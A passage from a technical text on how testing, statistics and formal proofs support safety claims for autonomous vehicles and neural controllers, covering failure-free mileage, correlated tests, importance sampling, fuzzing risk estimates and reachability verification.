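In the 2019 study, the claim is that the car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Before any road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the developers have met a stricter goal of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. She also believes that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

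The worst prior for a clean record has just two possible failure rates. It places the probability θ at exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It places the rest just above p, where the claim is false but clean miles take longest to reveal it. After n clean miles, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the distance the car must drive without a fatality.

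| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 49% | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The first and third figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the formula gives the others. An assessor who starts with about 49% confidence needs the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

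The saving in the third row comes almost entirely from the prior. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 69 million miles raise her confidence in a much weaker claim to 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on where the 90% came from. It could come from a simple safety monitor, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or from the record of similar systems that passed the same checks. Zhao and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

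The method also cannot go beyond the assessor's stated beliefs. If she has stated no belief about failure rates below ε, no number of failure-free miles will give her any confidence in a limit lower than ε.

Less demanding uses require only modest test distances. Under the 3/n bound, showing that a vehicle on a closed industrial site fails at most once in 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 failure-free miles. If testers are already 90% confident before the test that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

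### When tests are not independent

Suppose the developers record 3,000 crossings without a failure over 30 days, and the controller's success depends mainly on the weather. If the weather stays the same throughout each day, they have closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Failures can also cluster when one error corrupts the software's memory and makes the next more likely.

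*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how suspecting such clustering affects an assessor's confidence. She wants to show that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and she starts with 75% confidence that it fails on at most one in 100,000. If she is sure that the tests are independent, every failure-free test raises her confidence, but if she gives any weight to clustering, her confidence rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

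A system that fails independently on one demand in 100,000 has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests without a failure. A system that fails slightly more often than the requirement allows, but whose every test repeats the result of the first, has a 99.99% chance of a clean run of any length. A longer clean run therefore favours repeated results more strongly over independent ones as the explanation. In practice, results might repeat because all the tests are too easy or because the monitor misses violations.

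The decline in confidence stops if the system might have no faults, since a perfect system would also pass any number of tests. If the assessor starts out 70% confident that the system is perfect and 10% confident that the tests are positively correlated, her confidence levels off at about 87.5%. For self-driving software, which nobody expects to be perfect, a few isolated failures can eventually leave her more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against positive correlation.

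These are worst-case results, and an assessor with good reasons to believe that the test runs are independent may draw a less pessimistic conclusion. Such reasons are easier to find in simulation than in road driving, because testers can reset the system and draw a new scene before every run.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change during testing. If developers repair or retrain the controller partway through, the earlier tests were of a different system, and strictly speaking the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero. Discarding the earlier results seems wasteful when the change is small.

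Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2020 how much of the evidence from an old version an assessor can keep for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million failure-free miles, the number its assessor needed given that she was 90% confident beforehand. How many miles the new version needs depends on how sure she is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
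|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same figures apply if the software stays the same but the cars move to another city. Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor's strong belief about the design goal applied only to the old version. She believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

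More failure-free miles with the old version can increase the number of miles required for the new one. An extremely long failure-free record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. Developers who update their software every few weeks may therefore never complete the required miles for any version, unless they can show that each update did not make the software worse.

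### When the record omits the kind of failure

Many test records show that a failure happened but not what kind it was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that conservative methods can produce dangerously optimistic results when applied to such records. They considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

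If the record contains no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows only that a mistake occurred calculates that about 10 billion further correct decisions will restore her 95% confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was, and considers the worst prior for that kind, needs about 10 trillion.

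The difference arises because a monitor can meet its overall target while almost never making one particular kind of mistake. If a monitor has just allowed a dangerous manoeuvre, a cautious assessor must allow for the possibility that a good monitor would hardly ever do this, which would make the mistake strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the record doesn't include the kind of mistake, the calculation treats it as one that a good monitor might easily have made. An assessor who knows the kind of mistake and cannot rule out that good monitors never make it will not regain her confidence, however long the monitor then runs without failing.

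Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest result. In a braking campaign, it is easier to save the full run whenever the monitor reports a violation.

### Failure probability per scenario

Miles are a crude unit for a braking controller, because most of them contain no pedestrian. In their 2025 paper on the statistics of scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues use the probability of failure per scenario instead. If testers divide the operational profile into groups of scenarios, the overall probability is

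P(fail) = sum over groups of (share of use × failure probability within the group)

Suppose 8% of crossings are both dark and slippery, and the controller fails on one in 1,000 of these and one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure probability is 0.08 × 0.001 + 0.92 × 0.00001, or about 8.9 in 100,000. Dark, slippery crossings account for about 90% of that probability.

Koopman's warning that many repairs may achieve little applies to ordinary software too. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

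Mileage-based and scenario-based testing are two ways to spend a testing budget when engineers repair whatever the tests find. Mileage-based testing draws scenarios from the operational profile, while scenario-based testing gives each group of scenarios a fixed number of tests. Neither method always produces the safer car. Suppose there are ten groups and 1,000 tests, and the car's only fault affects 1% of the scenarios in one group. Scenario-based testing spends 100 tests on each group.

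| Faulty group's share of traffic | Chance of missing the fault, scenario-based | Chance of missing the fault, mileage-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.7% |

Scenario-based testing does better here if the faulty group makes up less than a tenth of traffic, because the group then gets more tests than it would if they were drawn from the profile. If the group is common, most of the scenario-based tests go to groups that have no fault. When a fault is spread evenly over all the groups, scenario-based testing does better only if its tests are more likely to trigger the fault than ordinary driving is. Testers can achieve this if they know which conditions are dangerous, but if they are mistaken about the conditions, their tests may be less likely to trigger the fault than ordinary driving is.

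### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each run receives a weight:

weight = frequency of the scene in use / frequency of the scene in the tests

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

With the figures above, 10,000 crossings drawn from the operational profile would contain about 0.9 failures on average, with a 41% chance of none. If the testers instead make half of the crossings dark and slippery, they can expect about five failures, and the chance of seeing none falls below 1%. Each failure in the dark on a slippery road has a weight of 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16, so five failures give an estimate of 5 × 0.16 / 10,000, or 8 in 100,000, which is close to the true value.

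This method helps less when no run fails. There are then no weights to add, so the estimate is zero, and the upper bound is about 3 times the largest weight, divided by n. Here the largest weight is 0.92 / 0.5 = 1.84, for crossings that are not both dark and slippery. So 3,000 clean runs exclude failure probabilities above 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for the same number drawn from the profile. The limit is higher because testing the dangerous scenes more often leaves fewer runs to detect failures elsewhere. If the developers can rule out failures elsewhere by other means, only the weight for dark and slippery crossings, 0.16, matters, and the limit falls to 0.016%.

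The weights also depend on the assumed profile. Suppose the testers assume that 2% of crossings are dark and slippery, when the true share is 8%. Each failure then has a weight of 0.04, and the same five failures give an estimate of 2 in 100,000, a quarter of the correct figure. The profile can also change as new roads open, roadworks start, or cars begin to operate at night.

The testers must also know how likely their method was to choose each scene. They know this if they fixed the test distribution in advance, but usually not if they used a search that picks each scene based on earlier results.

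## Probability claims drawn from a guided search

The 3/n bound comes from raising the chance of passing one test, 1 − p, to the power n, which assumes that the n tests are independent. A guided search uses earlier results to choose each new scene, so its runs are not independent.

Suppose the braking controller fails in 1% of the scenario space, all of it around 25 km/h in good light. With 3,000 uniformly random runs, the chance of missing the failure is less than one in a trillion. A guided search might make 2,900 of its runs on slippery roads at close to 40 km/h, where margins are small, and draw only 100 uniformly at random from the whole space. Its chance of missing the failure is about 37%. Testers who put n = 3,000 into the formula would report, at 95% confidence, that less than 0.1% of the space fails, although the true share is 1%.

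The bound can also be too pessimistic. When robustness leads the search towards the failure, as it often did on the F-16 model, a guided campaign that finds no failure is stronger evidence than the same number of random runs. The number of runs does not show whether the bound is too pessimistic or too optimistic. Testers can still apply the bound to any runs they reserved for random sampling, but this leaves out the guided runs. Including them requires an extra assumption, either about the shape of the robustness function or about how the search makes discoveries.

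### A model of the untested scenes

A pass by 4 m and a pass by 4 cm count the same in the 3/n bound. One way to use the margins is to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested scene a predicted robustness and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested scenes and grows with distance from them. If the prediction is 2 m and the standard deviation is 1 m, the probability of a violation in that scene is about 2%.

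After a clean campaign, testers want to know whether any scene violates the specification. In *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang and Arcaini (2021) estimate this by fitting a Gaussian process to the campaign's robustness values and searching the fitted model for points where robustness may be lowest. They then calculate the probability that robustness is positive at all of these points, and use it as their confidence that no violation exists. Multiplying the separate probabilities would be wrong, because robustness values at neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together. Ten points that each have a 2% chance of a violation give a confidence of 82% if their robustness values are independent, but 98% if the values are perfectly correlated.

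A tester would want such a number to rise as clean runs accumulate and to stay low when a violation exists. Zhang and Arcaini studied these two properties, monotonicity and soundness, in experiments. Neither should be expected to hold in every case. If a run passes with a margin of 7 cm where the model predicted 3 m, confidence ought to fall, even though the run is clean. Researchers can check soundness only on systems whose true status they know, so a good result there carries over to a new system only if that system's robustness function has a similar shape.

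The claim depends on how quickly robustness can change between scenes. A common model sets the correlation between two scenes a distance D apart to

exp(−D² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which margins stay similar. Suppose runs at light levels of 0.1 and 0.2 both passed by 3 m, and the model starts from an average of 3 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. It predicts a margin of 3 m at a light level of 0.15 whatever the length scale, but its certainty varies greatly.

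| Length scale | Standard deviation at 0.15 (m) | Probability of a violation at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 7% |

Programs usually estimate the length scale from the runs. If the margins changed gradually from one tested light level to the next, the estimate will be long. The model will then give a probability close to 1 that the controller is safe at 0.15, even though a controller that fails only between 0.14 and 0.16 would produce the same runs.

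Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, base their confidence on coverage instead. Their measure combines how much of the whole space the search has explored with how hard it has searched where robustness is low. On common benchmarks, they found that the values were reasonable and differed between specifications. Such values can help testers decide where to run more simulations. But before reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that no violation exists, testers would have to check that about nine in ten systems with that score have none. The measure also relies on low robustness to indicate where violations lie, so it can mislead when a fault is surrounded by inputs that pass with high robustness.

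Both measures concern whether a violation exists anywhere in the space, not how much of the space fails or how often the system would fail in use.

### Splitting the space into regions

Part-X, the search that Pedrielli and colleagues ran on the F-16 model, does estimate how much of the space fails. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each region of the space, which helps with jumps in robustness, since a model of one region doesn't have to fit what happens in another. On the F-16, it worked as follows:

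1. In each undecided region, the program collects at least 30 runs. It then adds runs where the model suggests that robustness could be lower than the lowest value so far.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the region's runs.
3. At many random points in the region, it calculates the predicted robustness minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations. If the lowest of these values is clearly above zero, it classifies the region as satisfying the specification. If the highest is clearly below zero, it classifies the region as violating.
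4. It cuts every region that is still undecided in half, along a randomly chosen parameter, and starts again on the halves. It stops cutting a region that has become very small.
5. In each round it also spends 100 runs on regions it has already classified, with more runs where the model gives a higher chance of violation. If the new results no longer support a classification, the region becomes undecided again.

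For example, a point with a predicted margin of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m has a lower value of 0.11 m, which is compatible with a safe region. If the standard deviation is instead 0.3 m, the lower value is −0.09 m, and the region stays undecided.

The search ends when the budget runs out or no undecided regions remain. The program then estimates the falsification volume, the share of the scenario space's volume where the specification is violated. It can also make this estimate from another search tool's runs, by splitting and classifying the space without adding runs of its own. Developers could therefore apply it to a finished campaign that found no violations.

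### The F-16 estimates

The table gives falsification volumes in parts per million. The Part-X figures are averages over the 50 campaigns at each altitude, and the random-simulation figures come from all 250,000 simulations.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X estimate | 95% interval | Random sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300.0 | 687 | 671 to 702 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 | 4.9 | 0 to 12.0 | 2.3 |
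| 2,338.4 | 3.3 | 0 to 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 3.1 | 0 to 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350.0 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 |

At 2,300 ft the two methods agree closely. At 2,338.5 ft no campaign found a failure, and the interval includes zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such a result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the estimated volume is tolerable or the search should continue.

The worst dive from 2,338.4 ft ended only 0.04 ft below ground. Much the same dive from 2,338.5 ft clears the ground by 0.06 ft, the smallest margin found at that altitude, so the true failure volume there may well be zero. The estimate hardly changes between the two altitudes, so it cannot be used to distinguish a tiny region of real failures from a near miss.

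The intervals reflect only the variation among the 50 campaigns, so they cannot reveal an error that all the campaigns share. In a test on Himmelblau's function, a standard mathematical surface, Part-X estimated that the function was below zero over 17.7% of the area, while random sampling gave 17.0%. The Part-X estimates barely varied between campaigns, so their spread did not reflect this difference. A more cautious version of the estimate, which also counts the undecided regions, averaged 32% in the same test.

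Five thousand clean random runs can exclude, at 95% confidence, only volumes above about 600 parts per million. The upper end of the Part-X interval at 2,338.5 ft is nearly 70 times lower. Most of this gain comes from the Gaussian processes, which estimate robustness between the runs. The proofs that limit Part-X's classification errors require robustness to be smooth within each of a set of regions, and each model to fit its initial runs well. They also assume that testers know some of the models' settings, including the length scales, but in practice testers have to estimate these from the runs. If a fault is much narrower than the distance between runs, these assumptions may be false and the volume estimate much too low.

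### Existence, volume and frequency

The falsification volume and the probability that a falsifying input exists are different quantities, although Pedrielli and colleagues write that the first can be read as the second. At 2,300 ft the volume is about 0.07%, but every campaign found a failure, so the probability that one exists is 100%.

The volume is also different from the probability of failure in use. It equals that probability only if every point in the scenario space is equally likely. The steep dives in the F-16 runs are rare in ordinary flight, and some of the starting angles may be much more common than others. If no scene is more than c times as common in use as it would be under uniform sampling, then

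P(fail in use) ≤ c × falsification volume

for uses that fall within the scenario space. With a volume of 3 parts per million and c = 50, the limit is 150 parts per million. The actual figure could be zero, if the failing scenes never occur in practice. To find c, engineers need the operational profile, which a falsification campaign does not provide.

### Partitioning by conformal regression

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also divides the space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, but uses conformal regression instead of the Gaussian processes. In the simplest form of conformal regression, testers train a program to predict robustness from the parameters, then run fresh scenes drawn at random from a stated distribution and record the size of each prediction error. With 99 fresh runs and a target of 95%, they take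 the 95th smallest error, d. The robustness of one more scene drawn from the same distribution will lie within d of its prediction with a probability of at least 95%, even if the predictions are poor.

If the lowest prediction in a region is 3 m and d is 1.2 m, the testers label the region safe. If d is 4 m, the range includes both positive and negative values, so they split the region and repeat the process on each part.

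This guarantee requires the next scene to come from the same distribution as the fresh runs, but it doesn't require robustness to be smooth. It applies to one random scene, not to every scene in the region, so the system could still fail in about 5% of the scenes testers draw from a region they label safe at the 95% level.

With m fresh runs, the highest probability the technique can support is m / (m + 1), so a claim of one failure in a million needs about a million fresh runs in each region. The 3/n bound requires a number of runs of the same order. The technique gives testers a map of the regions and their margins, but they still need to run the independent tests.

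Testers must specify the sampling distribution in advance, which Pedrielli and colleagues consider a possible drawback. It can also be an advantage, because if testers draw scenes from the operational profile, the guarantee applies to the probability of failure in use, at least in simulation. Part-X instead estimates the volume of the failing region.

### Tests as a sample of species

Software testers have borrowed a different approach from ecology. A biologist who keeps catching new species of beetle can conclude that many more remain. Similarly, a tester whose inputs keep reaching new parts of a program can conclude that many parts remain unreached.

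Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, distinguish three quantities:

- The residual risk is the probability that the next test input triggers a bug that testers have not yet found.
- The discovery probability is the probability that the next input reaches something new, such as an unvisited block of code.
- The coverage rate is the average number of new things that the next input reaches.

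The residual risk cannot exceed the discovery probability, because an undiscovered bug is something new. The discovery probability cannot exceed the coverage rate, because an input that reaches anything new reaches at least one new thing. An upper limit on either the discovery probability or the coverage rate is therefore also an upper limit on the residual risk.

Testers can estimate the coverage rate with the same Good–Turing estimate that applies to surprises in traffic. If any one of the n runs had come last, it would have added only the items that appear in no other run. Averaged over all the runs, the number of items added this way is the count of items found in exactly one run, divided by n. The argument works only if the order of the runs doesn't matter, as with independent draws from a fixed distribution.

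Program code causes a problem because an input that enters a new part of a program usually reaches many new blocks at once. In an imaginary program described by Lee and Böhme, most inputs follow paths of 20 to 30 blocks, but a rare branch, first taken in run 100, leads to paths of about 1,000 blocks.

| Runs | Blocks seen once | Good–Turing | Runs containing such a block | Dependency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
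| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

An average of 10.21 new blocks per run is possible, but it says nothing useful about a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The dependency-aware estimator therefore counts runs instead of blocks:

discovery probability ≈ runs containing at least one item seen once / n

This is the share of runs that would have added something new if they had come last. Run 100 counts once, no matter how many blocks it reached.

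Lee and Böhme tested both estimators on eight real programs, using a search that did not adapt its inputs to earlier results. They compared each estimate with what an equal number of further runs discovered. For the database program Sqlite3, the discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. Testers waiting for the dependency-aware estimate to reach that level would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, while those waiting for the Good–Turing estimate would have stopped after almost six hours. For the network program Libpcap, both estimates were far too high.

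These errors waste time but are on the safe side. In a separate test on four programs with real bugs, the new estimator's average error was 38 to 348 times the actual residual risk, and Good–Turing's was 124 to 3,557 times. Most newly reached code contains no bug, so the discovery probability is usually a loose upper limit on residual risk. But until a bug appears, testers can count only the code they have reached. A bug triggered by a rare value in code already reached doesn't change that count, so a program with many such bugs could have a higher residual risk than the estimate suggests.

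### Adaptive bias

Most modern fuzzers are guided. A greybox fuzzer keeps every input that reached new code and modifies those inputs to make more, so the chance of reaching a given bug changes during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error in probability estimates adaptive bias.

Suppose a fuzzer reaches a new part of a program in run 900 and keeps that input. It then tries 100 variants, most of which reach the same code. The Good–Turing estimate depends on how many parts of the program have been reached exactly once, so it falls, even though the fuzzer is now more likely to find an error just beyond that code. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to her limit might need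 a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

They proposed two kinds of correction, which Lee and Böhme later tested on the same eight programs. Reset counts only items seen once since the fuzzer kept its latest new input, or its latest few, and divides that count by the total number of runs. Mean Local estimates the discovery probability separately for each kept input, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Lee and Böhme also made a dependency-aware version of Mean Local.

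| Estimator | Typical error in guided campaigns |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, dependency-aware | about 33 times too high |

For a clean campaign, an estimate that is 33 times too high is much safer than one that is 2,600 times too low, although it may keep testers working long after they could have stopped. The estimate is too high partly because newly kept inputs have a high default value until the fuzzer has tried changing them. The correction for adaptive bias works only if the averaging reflects how the fuzzer actually picks its inputs.

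Even an accurate estimate of residual risk in this sense would describe only the next input the fuzzer generates. It would not be a share of the input space, nor would it be a probability of failure in use, because users do not choose inputs the way a fuzzer does.

### From program code to continuous control

To apply this approach to the braking controller, testers have to decide what counts as a species. A compiler divides a program into a finite number of blocks, but every run of a continuous system differs slightly from every other. Unless the testers group runs together, each run is a new species, and the estimated discovery probability is always 1.

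Grouping runs into cells does not limit the chance of a violation, because a violation can lie in a cell that the tests have already visited. Suppose the testers make 1,500 uniformly random runs of the braking campaign. With ten bins per parameter there are 100,000 cells, and about 1,478 of them will contain exactly one run, which gives a discovery probability of 98.5%. With two bins per parameter there are only 32 cells, each with about 47 runs, and the estimate drops to zero. Both figures correctly describe the chance of reaching a new cell.

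The species must therefore correspond to the ways the system can fail. For the F-16, testers could define species by the order in which the collision-avoidance software moves through its stages. For the braking controller, they could use events such as losing track of the pedestrian or reclassifying her. Only a failure caused by a new sequence of events would then count as a new species, so another case of recognising the pedestrian a little too late would not.

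Another difficulty is that a driving simulator may need several seconds per test, while fuzzers can run thousands of tests per second. When the tests have seen no item exactly once, Lee and Böhme set the count of such items to 1 so that the estimate does not become zero. With 1,500 simulations, the lowest possible estimate is therefore 1 in 1,500, far above most targets for safety-critical systems.

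Control systems have an advantage over ordinary programs because each run gives a robustness value as well as a pass or fail verdict. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies extreme value statistics to a similar problem. Differential fuzzing looks for large differences between a program's results on similar inputs, and the paper estimates how likely further runs are to find a larger difference than any so far. Testers of control systems could similarly estimate the chance that further runs find a robustness below zero. They would have to assume that the lowest values so far indicate how lower ones behave, which is doubtful if the remaining failure has a different cause.

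*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) takes the idea of undiscovered items away from program code altogether. It deals with models in which chance events have probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters. For each requirement there is a candidate region of the parameter space where testing might expose a problem, and the size q of a region is the probability that one random draw lands in it. After k independent draws, the expected number of regions that the tests have not yet reached, weighted by severity w, is

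sum over requirements of w × (1 − q)^k

With two equally serious requirements and regions of 1% and 0.1%, this comes to 0.37 after 1,000 draws, almost all of it from the smaller region, and to 0.05 after 3,000. Testers need to know the sizes of the regions but not how they overlap, and the approximation used to find the regions adds its own error. The draws must also be independent, so testers who wanted this certificate for a guided campaign would have to run a separate random sample.

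## What a formal proof adds and what it leaves open

A violation could still lie between the runs of a clean campaign, however many there are. A formal proof covers every point in the scenario space. A grid of runs combined with a known Lipschitz constant is one kind of proof. For closed loops with neural controllers, engineers more often compute reachable sets or look for barrier certificates.

### Reachable sets

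A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. Verifiers, the programs that attempt proofs, can rarely compute this set exactly. Instead, they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set, and check the larger set for unsafe states.

Suppose a controller slows a car as it approaches a crossing. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the speed v, in m/s, and sets a deceleration of v − 5 m/s². The car starts at 10 to 11 m/s and must be below 8 m/s after two seconds.

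The simplest method works with intervals. At first the deceleration is between 5 and 6 m/s², so the method puts the next speed between 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 m/s and 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 m/s. The true range is narrower, 9.5 to 10.4 m/s, because a car at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² and a car at 11 m/s brakes at 6 m/s². Intervals do not record which speed goes with which deceleration, and the error grows at every step.

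| Method | Speed after 2 s (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 5.6 to 5.7 | Safe |
| Intervals | 2.3 to 9.0 | Unknown |
| Intervals, starting range split in half | 4.0 to 7.4 | Safe |

With a neural controller, the verifier also has to bound the network's output over the whole set of states, which adds error. Modern tools use shapes more complex than intervals to preserve some of the relationships between quantities. They also split the starting set into pieces, but the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of dimensions.

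### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is negative in every starting state.
- B is zero or higher in every unsafe state.
- No run can take B from below zero to zero or above.

Together these conditions mean that no run ever reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts. For the car in the braking campaign, a natural candidate is the stopping distance minus the gap:

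B = v² / (2a) − gap

where a is the deceleration under full braking. On a road with a friction of 0.4, a is 3.9 m/s². At 40 km/h and 25 m from the pedestrian, B is −9.3 m. While the car brakes fully, its stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap, so B stays constant. Before the controller recognises the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake and B rises by 11.1 m every second, reaching zero after about 0.83 seconds.

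The certificate therefore proves that the car stops in time from this starting point if recognition takes less than 0.83 seconds. This agrees with runs 3 and 4 of the campaign, in which recognition took 0.8 and 0.9 seconds. To complete the proof, engineers would have to show that the network always recognises the pedestrian in time, which is much harder than the algebra.

Certificates are one way to establish an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. In one approach that Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe, engineers use their insight to propose an invariant and a program checks it. If nobody finds one that works, it remains unknown whether the system meets its requirement.

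### The premises that remain

A proof is sound if its method never accepts a false claim. A sound proof replaces the first premise, that the search would have found any existing violation. For an F-16 starting at 2,400 ft, such a proof would rule out even a failure occupying one billionth of the scenario space, which no feasible number of random runs could do.

A formal proof does not change the other three premises, so a proof for the braking controller would leave the questions about the van, the glare and the car behind as open as a campaign that finds no failures does.

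Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give two examples from a yearly competition for verifying closed loops with neural controllers. In one, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, three tools proved that the pilot's aircraft stays more than 100 ft above or below the other if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Two of the tools found a violation when the pilot makes the worst choice. The proofs for the middle acceleration are correct, but the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot could choose.

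The other example is a pendulum controller, which three tools proved safe when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which can only model continuous updates, found a violation. Either result is useful only to someone who knows how the real controller updates.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the general point as a formula. In words, it is

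guarantee about the model + true assumptions → guarantee about the real system

A survey of 104 papers on control, verification and the monitoring of systems in use found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Assumptions about the model, such as how it simplifies the system, made up 53.8% of the survey's labels. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5%, and were less common than expected even among papers with safety guarantees. Papers also rarely stated what they assumed about a neural network, and many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states.

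One of the papers guaranteed safety if no more than a fixed number of sensor readings went missing in any window of a given length, an assumption precise enough for engineers to check against a log from the real sensor. The survey covers only published papers, so it may not reflect what companies record internally, and some papers may have omitted assumptions for lack of space. Even so, readers who want to apply a published proof to a real car will often have to work out the perception assumptions on their own.

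### How an unknown verdict differs from a clean campaign

When an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier returns "unknown", because the overlap may contain only states that the method added and the system cannot reach. Although the analysis covers every starting point, this verdict doesn't show whether any of them leads to an unsafe state. A falsification campaign that finds no failures does show that the tested points are safe, but it provides no result for the rest.

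The two results can even move the probability of safety in opposite directions. Suppose a sound verifier proves 60% of safe systems and returns "unknown" for the others. It doesn't search for counterexamples, so it returns "unknown" for every unsafe system. If an engineer gave the system even odds of being safe, an unknown verdict lowers that to

0.4 / (0.4 + 1) = 29%

whereas a clean campaign never lowers it. If the tool also found counterexamples in 60% of unsafe systems, an unknown verdict would leave the odds even.

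Whether a verdict is unknown often depends on the tool. The table shows the results Sasaki and colleagues report for three of the four tools in the 2026 competition.

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |
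| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |

CROWN-Reach proved the double pendulum safe by splitting its starting set into 225 pieces. JuliaReach produced a proof for the quadrotor only after its developers shrank the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves one trillionth of the volume. A reader who saw only the word "proved" could badly misjudge how much the proof covers. The last two rows suggest that developers can also make proofs easier by training the controller differently.

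### How large a system tools can prove safe

The networks in this competition have at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons. A braking controller that works directly from camera images may have 1.8 million inputs.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the best ones scale to more than a million neurons for some properties, such as whether small changes to an input can alter the output. In a closed loop, the tool must analyse the network again at every control step, starting from a set that already includes the errors from earlier steps. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA proved it safe only for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original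 volume.

### Testing and model checking on the same systems

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) compared model testing with model checking on 11 models from an aerospace and defence company. The models were written in Simulink, a widely used simulation language, and the company had planted faults in them based on its experience. For each of 92 requirements, the researchers ran a robustness-guided search 30 times, with 150 steps per run. They also applied QVTrace, a commercial model checker that translates the model and the requirement into logic and looks for a proof or a counterexample.

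| | Guided search | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 40 | 23 |
| Requirements proved | None | 41 |
| Average time | 5.8 minutes per run | 0.63 s per proof, 2.2 s per violation |

The search found every violation that the model checker found, plus 17 others. Together the two methods settled 81 requirements and left 11 open.

Repeating the search 30 times helped considerably. Two violations in a model that hands control to an autopilot appeared in only one run of 30, while the model checker found all six violations in that model in about 0.2 seconds each. If a run has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a violation, all 30 runs will miss it about 36% of the time.

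The model checker had trouble with large and complex systems. It could not translate the aircraft autopilot, in which the search found five violations. It could translate a version from which the researchers had removed the wind and simplified some of the mathematics, but a proof about that version would not cover the effects of wind. The model checker also could not handle the one neural network, which had two hidden layers, and the search found no violations in it.

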